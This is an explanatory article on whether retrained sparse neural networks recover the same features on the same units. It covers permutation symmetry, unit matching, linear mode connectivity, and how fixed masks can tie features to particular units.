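# Do Sparse Networks Relearn the Same Features on Different Units? Retraining and the Identity of Learned Mechanisms

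## Units, features, circuits and what sparse retraining means

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one component affects the next, until the network does some task well. Training normally starts from random weights, so two networks with the same design, trained on the same data, end up with different weights, often with nearly equal performance. Researchers still find similar detectors in both networks. Whether those detectors are the same mechanism is a hard question, and it is harder for sparse networks, in which most connections are zero or only a few components are active or present.

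InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers designed in 2014, has ten curve detectors, which are neurons in a layer called 3b that respond to curved lines. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues spent months studying these ten for *Curve Detectors* (2020). One of them is channel 379 ("channel" is the usual word for a neuron that applies the same weights at every position in the image). It fires in about 11% of cases across the image dataset, most strongly for curves of one orientation. As a curve rotates away from that orientation, the channel stops firing and another of the ten starts.

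If someone trained InceptionV1 again from new random weights, the detector for this orientation might turn up on channel 401 (an invented number) instead of channel 379. The channel number is only a label, so this change alone doesn't make the detector a different mechanism. Swapping channels 379 and 401 in the second network, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, would leave the network's computation exactly the same. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the common outcome in ordinary networks, where a layer often ends up with essentially the same set of features each time, shuffled among its neurons. The argument that channel numbers are only labels is weaker for sparse networks. If a fixed pattern connects each channel to only some of the channels before it, then 379 and 401 have different inputs, and swapping them would break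 the pattern.

The answer affects much of research practice. In *Zoom In*, the essay that set much of this field's vocabulary, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) imagined a "periodic table of visual features" that researchers could fill in once and use for every model. If features and circuits do not recur across models, they wrote, the field would have to pick a handful of important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

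### The vocabulary

A *unit* is a single numbered neuron, convolutional channel, or attention head in a network. Attention heads move information between positions in the text in a transformer, the design behind today's language models. A unit's *activation* is the value it outputs for a given input. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve facing left. Sometimes one unit carries one feature, but more generally a feature is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the activations of several units. The single-unit case is a direction with all its weight on one unit.

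Features often belong to a *feature family*, a set of related features that together cover a range, as the curve detectors do for orientation. A list of individual neurons can miss part of a family. The ten curve neurons in layer 3b leave gaps at some orientations, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports curve features that fill such gaps and lie along directions across several neurons.

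A *circuit* is a set of features or units, together with the weights between them, that carries out a task. The curve detectors in 3b take much of their input from simpler curve detectors one layer earlier. Olah and colleagues found that the positive weights between an early detector and a later one of the same orientation are laid out in the shape of a curve, so the later unit is excited by a matching piece of curve at each point along that shape. Early detectors of the opposite orientation inhibit the later unit.

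Researchers choose how finely to divide a circuit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) divides circuits about as finely as the architecture allows. Each node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single read from or write to the residual stream (the running record that passes from layer to layer), and every nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge. One of the paper's circuits, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, determines whether a string in Python code should close with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron is positive on either kind of quotation mark, and a second is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type forward.

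A *run* is one training of a network from one random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and usually the order of the data. *Redundancy* is the presence of several components that can each do the same job. It makes circuits hard to delimit, because removing one of two redundant units may change nothing, which makes the unit seem unused when it is not. Gao and colleagues found apparently redundant nodes when they worked out by hand how a model counts nested brackets. In a few cases they removed the extras and rescaled the rest, in effect treating several nodes as one. They thought this was harmless there, but warned that it can hide real structure.

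### Why one neuron may respond to several things

Many neurons do not seem to stand for just one thing. InceptionV1 has a neuron that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This is called polysemanticity, and the usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Superposition works as long as few features are active at once, because the active features can then be identified from the combination of neurons that fire. In InceptionV1, for instance, a dedicated car detector in one layer feeds a car feature in the next that is spread over neurons that mostly detect dogs, which causes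 few problems if cars and dogs seldom appear together. Where superposition holds, there is no single answer to which unit carries a feature, even within one training run.

A neuron can have several meanings even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with one neuron, either on or off, that must predict the next token (roughly, a word or piece of a word). Exactly one of four equally common features, A to D, is present at a time, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. The neuron with two meanings therefore gives the lower loss. The example implies that forcing activations to be sparse will not by itself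 produce one meaning per neuron.

Researchers disagree about how common polysemanticity is. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a co-author of both curve-detector essays and now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its standard examples. In his view, the cat-and-car neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped contour that cat faces and car fronts share. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, around 90% of neuron poles had one main job in Cammarata's preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, where a pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in the older GPT-2 XL have one main meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata's standard for a single meaning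 is too loose. If Cammarata is broadly right, it makes sense more often to ask whether a feature returned to the same unit, but his argument doesn't answer that question.

### Four procedures that pass for sparse retraining

Four different experiments have similar names because "sparse" can describe a network's weights, units or activations, and "retraining" can start from fresh or trained weights.

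To retrain a pruned network under its mask, the experimenter first trains a dense network, deletes most of its weights (often the smallest), and records which ones survived. This record is the mask M, a grid of ones and zeros. Training then starts over with M ⊙ W in place of each weight matrix W, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so deleted weights stay at zero. The mask, the architecture and the numbering of the units are fixed, but the surviving weights may change, and so may what each unit detects.

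What sparse retraining means depends on where the surviving weights start. An experimenter can draw them at random again, reset them to their values at the start of the first run, or continue training from their current values. In the last case, a feature that stays on its old unit has not been relearned. Bürgin and colleagues analyse the cleanest version, in which the mask counts as part of the architecture and every run draws its trainable weights independently. Even there, a mask made by pruning a trained network carries information about what that network learned, unlike a random mask.

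When a weight-sparse network is trained from scratch with a new seed, training determines its wiring. After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero, and they gradually reduce the fraction they keep from all of the weights to the target. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The architecture, the data and the fraction of weights that may be nonzero stay fixed from seed to seed, but the starting weights and the whole pattern of connections may change. Because the rule ranks weights by size alone, it treats all the neurons in a layer alike and doesn't reserve channel 379 for curves or any other feature.

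Repeats of this kind take a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, did train three seeds at each of five levels, from dense to 90% weight-sparse. They used a transformer of about 416 million parameters and a synthetic task of predicting the next step in short formal proofs.

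*Training a sparse autoencoder again on a fixed network.* A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller-purpose network that rewrites the activations of the first as a few active features out of many. In the version that Bricken and colleagues use, the activation vector x becomes

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where each dᵢ is a direction in activation space, fᵢ(x) is how active feature i is on this input, and b is a constant offset. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the fᵢ, which pushes most of them to zero. So the activations of the autoencoder are sparse, while the weights of the model under study may be entirely dense.

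Only the autoencoder changes between runs. The model's weights and any circuits it contains stay the same, so the model has not lost a feature that is missing from the second dictionary (the list of learned directions). The share of features with a match under a new seed ranges from 91.8% for a small dictionary in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) to under 4% in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which used different models and a strict matching rule.

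*Deleting units and training on* means removing chosen units from a trained network, such as all ten curve neurons, and then training the rest further on the same data and task. The deleted units stay out. The remaining weights start at their trained values but can all change, and surviving units may take on new features. The experiment tests whether the lost feature comes back and, if so, where.

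Redundancy can make the result of a deletion experiment misleading. If another component could already do the deleted one's job, performance holds up from the moment of deletion and the network has nothing to relearn. Measuring performance before training resumes is therefore as important as measuring it at the end. A variant of the experiment resets the chosen units to random weights and leaves them in place, so the feature could return to the same units, which permanent deletion rules out.

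Researchers also prune networks to find circuits, which is not retraining in any of these forms. To isolate the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues freeze unwanted nodes at their average activation and search for the smallest set of nodes that still performs the task to a chosen standard. The search changes a set of on-off switches but leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### Five senses of "same"

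Whether two runs seem to have learned the same mechanisms can depend on the level of comparison. Sheng and Fu extracted circuits from a dense and a 75% weight-sparse version of their transformer, then compared the same two models in different ways. The overlap was low, sometimes close to chance, when they compared groups of connections. It was much higher when they compared which attention heads the circuits used, but this head overlap fell sharply when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random.

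At least five standards are in use, listed here roughly from strict to loose. Meeting a stricter standard does not always mean meeting the looser ones. For example, two networks could have the same family of curve detectors but use it in different ways.

1. Same unit: the feature sits at the same address in both runs, so that channel 379 detects the same curve each time.
2. Same up to reordering: renumbering the units of one network, with their weights carried along, turns its circuit into the other's, exactly or nearly.
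3. Same feature family: both networks have detectors that cover the same range, though the number of detectors and their exact orientations may differ.
4. Same algorithm: both networks go through the same steps to reach the answer, whichever units or directions hold the intermediate results.
5. Same input-output behaviour: both networks give the same answers to the same inputs, whatever goes on inside.

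## Permutation symmetry and how units are matched between runs

The claim that a unit's number is only a label has a short proof. Take a network with one hidden layer:

f(x) = W₂ η(W₁x)

The matrix W₁ turns the input x into one number per hidden unit, the nonlinear function η acts on each number separately, and the matrix W₂ combines the results into the output. A common choice for η is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Row i of W₁ holds the incoming weights of unit i, and column i of W₂ holds its outgoing weights.

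Now let P be a permutation matrix, a grid of zeros and ones that reorders a list when it multiplies it. Its transpose Pᵀ undoes the reordering. If we replace W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ, every unit moves to a new position and takes its incoming and outgoing weights along. The new network computes

W₂Pᵀ η(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP η(W₁x) = W₂ η(W₁x)

The first step holds because η acts on every unit in the same way, so reordering before η gives the same result as reordering after it. The second holds because PᵀP is the identity. The argument also applies to the channels of a convolutional network and to attention heads, whose outputs a layer adds up. It assumes that any unit could have had any other unit's connections, and a fixed mask can rule this out.

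A layer of n units has n! orderings, which is 2 for two units and 3,628,800 for ten. The total for a deep network is the product of the counts for its layers. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) estimate this total at about 10^3498 for a plain network with three layers of 512 units, and 10^55109 for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

Training is equally likely to produce any of these orderings. The usual methods draw the starting weights of all units in a layer from the same distribution, so a starting point and its reordered copy are equally probable. Suppose two copies of a network start out identical except that units 1 and 2 are swapped, and both are trained on the same data in the same order. Their gradients are then also identical except for the swap, so the copies remain swapped versions of each other throughout training. Bürgin and colleagues conclude that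 in a fully symmetric layer the initialisation determines which neuron learns which feature.

### What happens when two networks are averaged

Reordering hidden units along with their weights doesn't change the function a network computes, but it greatly affects the result of averaging its weights with another network's. For example, suppose a network has two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with output weights 2 and 3. At x = (1, 3), the first unit gives ReLU(−2) = 0 and the second gives ReLU(4) = 4, so the output is 2·0 + 3·4 = 12. A copy with the two units and their output weights swapped gives 3·4 + 2·0 = 12.

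If we average the two networks' weights, the incoming weights (1, −1) and (1, 1) become (1, 0) at both positions, and both output weights become 2.5. Each hidden unit now computes ReLU(x₁) = 1, and the output is 2.5 + 2.5 = 5. The weights on x₂ have cancelled, so the averaged network contains neither of the original detectors, even though the two original networks computed the same function.

The loss barrier measures this kind of damage. For two networks with weights θ_A and θ_B and a loss L, it is

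B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over t from 0 to 1 of [ L(tθ_A + (1−t)θ_B) − tL(θ_A) − (1−t)L(θ_B) ]

The barrier is how far the loss rises above a straight line drawn between the two endpoint losses as the weights move in a straight line from one network to the other. In the example, if the correct output is 12 and the loss is squared error, both endpoints have a loss of zero, the midpoint has a loss of (12 − 5)² = 49, and the barrier is 49. Swapping the second copy's units back reduces the barrier to zero. Two networks are *linearly mode connected* when the barrier between them is close to zero.

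Independently trained networks usually have a high loss barrier between them, but the example shows that this need not mean they learned different things. In *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021) conjectured that the barrier comes almost entirely from the order of the units. They proposed that if networks are wide enough, most of the solutions that stochastic gradient descent (SGD, the standard training method) reaches would lie in a single basin once their units were suitably reordered. A basin is a region of low loss with no ridge on the straight lines between its points.

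Entezari and colleagues proved a version of this only for a wide, randomly initialised network with one hidden layer. They had no practical way to search all the orderings for trained networks, so they trained more than 3,000 networks and compared the barriers between real runs with the barriers between randomly reordered copies of a single run. The two sets of barriers behaved alike across architectures, datasets, widths and depths. This would happen if separate runs were reordered copies of each other, but it is weak evidence because networks with different features could also have barriers of similar height. A direct test needs a way to find a good ordering.

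### Matching units by their activations

The simplest method is to run both networks on the same inputs, record the activations, and compute the correlation between every unit in one network and every unit in the other. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, did this for four image classifiers trained from different random starting weights. They chose correlation because it ignores scale, so a unit whose activations are always twice those of its counterpart still counts as a perfect match.

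Suppose that networks A and B have three units each, with these correlations:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

If each unit in A is matched to its highest-scoring unit in B, A1 is matched to B2, A2 to B1 and A3 to B2, for a total of 2.3. This matching uses B2 twice and leaves out B3, so it is not a reordering. Of the six one-to-one pairings, the best is A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3, with a total of 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 2.0. The second-best pairs A3 with B2 and totals only 1.6, because A1's match then scores just 0.2.

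A layer of 500 units has too many possible pairings to check each one. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing in a time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of units. Subtracting a constant from a whole row or column changes the total of every complete pairing by the same amount, so the best pairing stays the best. The first step is to calculate how much each choice loses compared with the best in its row. A1's row becomes (0.8, 0, 0.7), A2's (0, 0.1, 0.7) and A3's (0.4, 0, 0.3). Every entry in the third column is at least 0.3, so any complete pairing loses at least that much on B3. Subtracting 0.3 from that column gives the rows (0.8, 0, 0.4), (0, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.4, 0, 0). No entry is negative, so no complete pairing can have a total below zero. A1–B2, A2–B1, A3–B3 uses only zeros and is therefore optimal. When the zeros don't allow a complete pairing, the algorithm keeps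 shifting rows and columns until they do.

A3 correlates at 0.6 with B2, but B2 is already matched with A1, so A3 gets a partner at only 0.3. That low match could be misread as a sign that A3 detects something B never learned. Li and colleagues suggested that one network might use six filters to cover a range of human faces while another uses five, leaving the sixth filter with an almost unrelated partner. They therefore also let several units share a partner, as in the first pairing above. The two methods agreed for most units, especially the well-matched ones, but where they disagreed, the one-to-one match was often much worse.

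Matching can also use the weights alone, without data. Two units with similar incoming and outgoing weights probably have similar functions. The layers cannot be solved independently, because reordering one layer's units also reorders the next layer's inputs. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that the joint problem is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers of weights, so no known efficient method always solves it. They instead fix the order of every layer but one, solve that layer with an assignment algorithm, move on to another, and repeat until nothing changes. This takes seconds to a few minutes and did about as well as activation matching. A third, much slower method, which learns the ordering by training on the loss of the averaged network, did slightly better than both.

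None of these methods is guaranteed to find the ordering with the lowest barrier. Activation matching instead maximizes the total correlation in each layer. In *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025) use matching to carry a mask from one run to another. Because a match may not give the lowest barrier, they check each one by measuring the barrier that remains. They found that matching works better as networks get wider.

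### Where the conjecture has held and where it has failed

Reordering units has worked most clearly for wide networks on small image datasets. Ainsworth and colleagues eliminated the barrier for plain networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and for wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. ResNet-20 needed 32 times its usual width for this, and a barrier remained at normal width. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, reordering cut the barrier for ResNet-50 by 67%.

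Such failures can't refute the conjecture. There are so many orderings that the search may have missed a good one, and Ainsworth and colleagues call the conjecture essentially impossible to disprove for any network of realistic width. They did construct solutions that no reordering connects, which shows that the architecture alone does not guarantee a single basin. SGD does not normally find such solutions, so the conjecture could still hold, but only as a claim about what SGD tends to learn. They also found that connectivity appeared only gradually during training, and they could not find it in the early stages.

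*REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) traced part of the remaining barrier to a simpler cause. Units in an averaged network vary much less from input to input than units in the original networks. If two matched units have equal variance and correlation ρ, the variance of their average is (1 + ρ)/2 times the original. In practice, matched units had a correlation of about 0.4, which leaves 70% of the variance in the first layer. The calculation doesn't extend rigorously to later layers, but the losses seem to build up. In an averaged network of 35 layers, the last layers gave almost the same activations whatever the input.

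The REPAIR method rescales and shifts each unit of the averaged network so that its mean and spread match those of the originals. This cut the barrier after matching from 76% to 20% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and left a barrier of 1.5% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The correlation of 0.4 between matched units matters more than the repaired barrier for judging whether runs learn the same mechanisms. At that correlation, one unit's activation accounts for only 16% of the variance in its partner's, so the two units in a typical matched pair were far from being the same detector.

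Even if networks can be connected in pairs after reordering, they may not all lie in one basin. If B and C each have a good ordering relative to A, the reordered B and C may still not be connected to each other. Sharma, Kwok and Denton (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, pointed out that the existing evidence covered only pairs. They gave the first evidence that a single ordering per network might be enough, by showing that barriers among three networks shrink as width grows. However, the barrier doesn't always shrink steadily. Zhan, Li and Wu, in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, studied networks with one hidden layer that learn to copy a fixed "teacher" network. They found that as width grows, the barrier after reordering follows a double-descent curve, falling, rising and falling again.

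A more serious problem is that the barrier can vanish without any matching at all. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged very wide networks exactly as they came out of training. For a ResNet-20 at 32 times its usual width, the average was only 2.7 percentage points less accurate than the originals. With the ordering that weight matching found, the loss was 5.1 points. Accuracy stayed high even when they shuffled one network's units at random before averaging. (To bring the loss barrier close to zero as well, they had to rescale the averaged network's outputs, which doesn't change its answers.)

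Ito and colleagues explain the low barrier by arguing that the two networks run side by side inside the averaged one. Each wide network uses only a small part of the space its activations could fill, and the weights of one produce little output from the activations of the other. At the midpoint, the output of layer ℓ is therefore close to the sum of the two original outputs, divided by 2^ℓ. The averaged network behaves like an ensemble of the two, which doesn't require any unit in A to correspond to any unit in B. When they weakened weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the networks filled more of the space and the effect disappeared. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) also studies connectivity as two computations that proceed almost independently within the merged network. So a low barrier in very wide networks is poor evidence that two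 runs share features, and even weaker evidence that their units correspond.

### Symmetries beyond reordering

Rescaling a ReLU unit, like reordering units, can change the weights without changing the network's function. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number a and dividing its outgoing weights by a has no effect, because ReLU(az) = a·ReLU(z) for any a > 0. In the earlier example, the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with output weight 3 could become ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂) with output weight 1.5. Averaging the weights of the original and rescaled networks gives an output of 13.5 at x = (1, 3) instead of 12, so rescaling can create a barrier too. Entezari and colleagues set rescaling aside because SGD tends towards solutions with balanced weights, which makes some scales more likely than others, while no ordering is more likely than another. Rescaling also does little to obscure a mechanism's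 identity, because the unit still responds to the same inputs and its activation correlations with other units stay the same.

Splitting a unit causes more trouble for matching. We can replace the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which has an output weight of 3, with two copies whose output weights are 1 and 2, or any other pair that adds up to 3. The network then has three hidden units instead of two but computes exactly the same function. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, describe the same freedom for attention heads, where two copies of a head can divide its output between them. The function therefore doesn't determine even the number of units. A one-to-one matching between the split network and the smaller one must leave one copy without a partner, although both networks contain the feature.

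Training can produce such copies. *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (Ziyin, 2024) proves that once two units have identical incoming and outgoing weights, gradient training can never separate them, because both receive the same updates. Weight decay, which shrinks weights, also pushes units towards this state. In the example, the squared weights add up to 17 in the original network and 14.5 in the average, whose two units are identical. The average fits the data badly, so reducing the error works against weight decay. Ziyin's theorem implies that the units become identical if weight decay is strong enough, and the paper shows that noisy gradients can have a similar effect.

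Transformers have a much larger set of symmetries. If a transformer uses RMSNorm, a common normalisation method, the whole residual stream can be rotated without changing the output, as long as every layer's weights are rotated to match. The stream's individual coordinates then have no special status, so a feature that lies along coordinate 7 in one network could lie along a mixture of hundreds of coordinates in an exactly equivalent one. Inside an attention head, the queries and keys (the vectors that determine which positions the head reads from) can also be changed by any invertible linear transformation, as long as the change to one cancels the change to the other.

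These extra symmetries explain much of the difficulty in matching transformers. Theus and colleagues trained small image transformers on CIFAR-10 and found a barrier of 1.69 for plain averaging, 0.45 with learned reorderings only, and zero once they also allowed rotations of the residual stream. For a small GPT-2-style language model, the three figures were 4.35, 1.58 and 0.41. Learning hardly changed the pairing of neurons and heads that weight matching had found, and most of the gain came from adjusting the rotation.

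The contrast is sharper in larger models. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) tested publicly available models that others had trained independently. For the one-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of language models, weight matching raised the barrier slightly, from 4.60 with plain averaging to 4.75. The barrier fell to 0.23 when Li and Shen trained rotations and other continuous transformations of both networks to lower the loss along the path between them. They kept the pairing of heads and neurons fixed for this, and when they let the pairing change, no pair did. The barrier stayed low for Pythia at 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a language model of about the same size, which suggests that training data or other details of training also matter. Because the method tunes the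 transformations to lower the barrier, its success shows that the two models have equivalent versions joined by a low-loss path, but it does not match the features of one model to those of the other.

### When the function determines the weights

In 1992, Héctor Sussmann addressed the converse question of how much two networks' weights can differ if the networks give the same output for every input. He showed that for networks with one hidden layer, one output and tanh activation, the two must have the same number of hidden units, and their weights can differ only in the order of the units and in their signs. The signs can differ because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the sign of every weight into and out of a unit, including its bias, doesn't change the network's output.

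The theorem applies only to networks in which every hidden unit contributes to the output and no two units can be merged into one. The second condition excludes split units, which would otherwise be counterexamples. Charles Fefferman and Scott Markel extended the result to deeper tanh networks in 1993, again under technical conditions.

Similar theorems now exist for attention. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier one about two attention layers that compute the same function. That theorem assumes that all the query, key, value and output matrices have full rank (no dimension of a head goes unused) and that no two heads in a layer have the same product of query and key matrices. The layers then have the same number of heads, and one becomes the other by reordering the heads and applying invertible transformations inside each. Weights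 drawn at random meet both assumptions with probability one, but training can push units towards the duplicates that the assumptions exclude.

Tran and colleagues then show that the way a model encodes word order affects how much freedom is left. Many current language models use rotary encodings, which rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Any transformation of the queries and keys must be compatible with these rotations, so it can only rotate and rescale pairs of coordinates. For a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the freedom from 4,096 adjustable numbers to 64. Rotary encodings don't reduce the freedom in the values and outputs.

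These theorems nearly imply that a function has one mechanism, up to relabelling. But they require two networks to agree on every possible input, and networks from separate training runs never do. At best, those networks give similar outputs on similar data, and they can still differ in ways that no symmetry explains. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example. A network that computes ReLU(x₁) and one that computes ReLU(x₂) then fit the data equally well, but no reordering, rescaling or splitting of units turns one into the other. They detect different features, and their outputs would differ only on an input where x₁ and x₂ differ.

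Reordering the n units in a hidden layer, along with their weights, gives n! networks that compute the same function, so a unit's index is arbitrary. This symmetry gives no reason to expect that training from a second seed will lead to one of those networks, or even near one. Successful matching isn't evidence of this either, because matching algorithms return a partner for every unit even when the two networks have nothing in common. Whether the partners detect the same features depends on the data and on training, and has to be measured in trained networks.

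## When a sparse wiring pattern ties a feature to a unit

Under a fixed mask, two units with different permitted inputs cannot be swapped. Suppose the mask connects unit 1 to inputs 1 and 2, and unit 2 to inputs 2 and 3. Swapping the units would give unit 1 a weight on input 3, which the mask does not allow, so a second training run under the same mask cannot produce the swapped network.

Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, proved a general version of this. If every unit in a layer has at least one permitted input, and no two units have the same set of them, then no reordering of the hidden units preserves the wiring. The proof starts at the network's inputs, whose order is fixed because each input is the same pixel in every run. A reordering of the first hidden layer that preserves the wiring must send each unit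 to a position with the same permitted inputs, and only its own position has them. So no unit in that layer can move, and the same argument applies to the next layer. Random masks almost always meet the condition, because there are more than 10^80 ways to remove 64 of a unit's 512 inputs and two units will hardly ever lose the same ones.

This argument gives every unit in a randomly masked network its own identity, but Lim and colleagues found that zeros in the masked positions were not enough to let them average separately trained networks without matching the units. They had to put large constant weights there instead. Their theorem covers only the wiring, so it does not guarantee that each feature returns to the same unit in every run. Bürgin and colleagues attribute the gap between the theorem and practice to the data.

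### What a unit can compute on its actual inputs

Bürgin and colleagues write the weights of a layer as

W_eff = F + D ⊙ W

Each run draws W at random and trains it, while F and D are the same in every run. F contains constant weights, and D scales the trainable ones. F is zero in both sparse and ordinary dense networks, but D is a mask of ones and zeros in a sparse network and all ones in a dense one.

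A missing connection often limits a unit less than you would expect from the wiring alone, because the inputs are correlated. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a unit with no connection to one pixel can get nearly the same information from the pixels around it. Two units with different connections may therefore be able to compute the same functions on photographs, even though their outputs would differ on random noise.

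Units that can compute the same function may still need very different weights to do it. The *realisation cost* of a function for a given unit is the smallest norm (square root of the sum of squares) of the trainable weights that lets the unit compute it on the inputs that actually occur. If the unit can't compute the function, the realisation cost is infinite. Gradient training tends towards small weights, even without weight decay, so a feature is more likely to end up on a unit that can compute it with small weights. *Neuron identifiability*, the consistent assignment of the same feature to the same unit across runs, should therefore depend on how much the total realisation cost rises when units exchange features.

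One of the paper's examples has four inputs that depend on only two numbers, s and t:

x = (s, εs, t, εt)

Here ε is a constant between 0 and 1. The mask connects unit 1 to the first and fourth inputs, and unit 2 to the second and third. Unit 1 therefore receives s at full strength and t only weakly, and the reverse is true for unit 2.

Suppose the network needs one detector for s and one for t, and ε is 0.1. Unit 1 can compute s with a weight of 1 on the first input. Unit 2 has to recover s from the second input, which is only 0.1s, so it needs a weight of 10. In the same way, t needs a weight of 10 on unit 1 and a weight of 1 on unit 2. The sum of squared weights is 1 + 1 = 2 for the natural assignment and 100 + 100 = 200 for the swapped one. For other values of ε, the sums are:

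| ε | s on unit 1, t on unit 2 | t on unit 1, s on unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | impossible |
| 0.1 | 2 | 200 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |

The mask is the same in every row, and the two units have no input in common, so the wiring never allows an exact swap. But when ε is 1, the first two inputs are identical, as are the last two, so each unit receives a perfect copy of the other's inputs. The units can then swap features without changing the network's behaviour on the data, which keeps the symmetry that the mask removed from the wiring. When ε is between its extremes, the mask ties features to units only partly.

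Whether a mask ties a feature to a unit also depends on the feature. A detector for s + t needs one weight of 1 and one of 1/ε on either unit. When ε is 0.1, the squared weights add up to 101 in both cases, so this mask doesn't tie the detector to either unit, although it strongly ties s and t to particular units.

For the general case, suppose the inputs to a layer vary in only k independent directions out of a possible d, and let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors along those directions. What unit i computes on these inputs then depends on just k numbers, which form a vector a, and its realisation cost is

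√[(a − vᵢ)ᵀ Sᵢ⁻¹ (a − vᵢ)], where Sᵢ = Uᵀ diag(dᵢ)² U

The vector vᵢ is the part of the unit's constant weights that acts on the actual inputs, and it is zero in a sparse network. The vector dᵢ is the unit's row of D. The matrix Sᵢ measures how much of each direction passes through the unit's mask. If two units have the same S, every feature is equally hard to implement on either, so the mask doesn't distinguish them.

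### Why random masks often have little effect

How much a random mask separates the units depends on what Bürgin and colleagues call the coherence of the inputs. Coherence is close to 1 when a single input carries a whole direction of variation, and it falls to k/d when the variation is spread evenly over all the inputs. In the example it equals 1/(1 + ε²), which is 0.99 when ε = 0.1 and reaches its minimum of 0.5 when ε = 1. The paper proves that when coherence is low enough, random masks give all units nearly the same S. Each unit can then compute any function the others can, at about the same cost.

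The authors expect low coherence in most real data and hidden layers, so they doubt that a mask alone will usually tie each feature to a particular unit. Consistent with this, they measured low coherence on MNIST in dense networks and in networks with only a mask, particularly in the later layers.

The guarantee weakens as masks get sparser. If a mask keeps each connection with probability p, the main term in the bound on how unevenly the mask treats different features is proportional to √((1 − p)/p). This factor is 1 when the mask keeps half the connections, 3 when it keeps a tenth and about 10 when it keeps a hundredth. In addition, a unit with fewer than k connections cannot compute every function of its inputs. For example, if the inputs vary in 50 directions and each unit has 20 connections, units will generally differ in which functions they can compute. The theory therefore allows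 very sparse masks to tie features to units, even though mildly sparse ones don't.

Bürgin and colleagues tested the role of coherence in a small sparse network with 128 hidden units and a mask that kept 15% of the connections. They trained it to compute ReLU(a + b) from two random numbers, each copied into one to ten of the 20 input positions. For each setting, they drew five masks and trained ten pairs of networks per mask. They could average two runs without first matching their units and keep the loss low when each number occupied one position (coherence 1), but the loss barrier was high when each occupied ten (coherence 0.1).

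At the same connection density, far more units can compute a + b when the input contains more copies of each number, which helps explain the difference. With one copy of each, a unit connects to both numbers with probability 0.15², or 2.25%, so only about three of the 128 units can compute the sum. With ten copies of each, about 65% of the units connect to at least one copy of each number, so about 83 can compute it.

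### Masks alone on image tasks

On MNIST, Bürgin and colleagues trained pairs of four-layer networks with 512 units in each hidden layer. Their mask removed 64 incoming connections per unit in the first three layers and 256 in the last. With zeros in the removed positions, the barrier between two runs was high, as it was for dense networks, and matching the units by their activations lowered it about as well as it did for dense networks. Reordering the units to match usually breaks the mask, so for this test they treated the weights as those of a dense network. The two runs had apparently learned similar features on different units, although the mask allowed no exact reordering.

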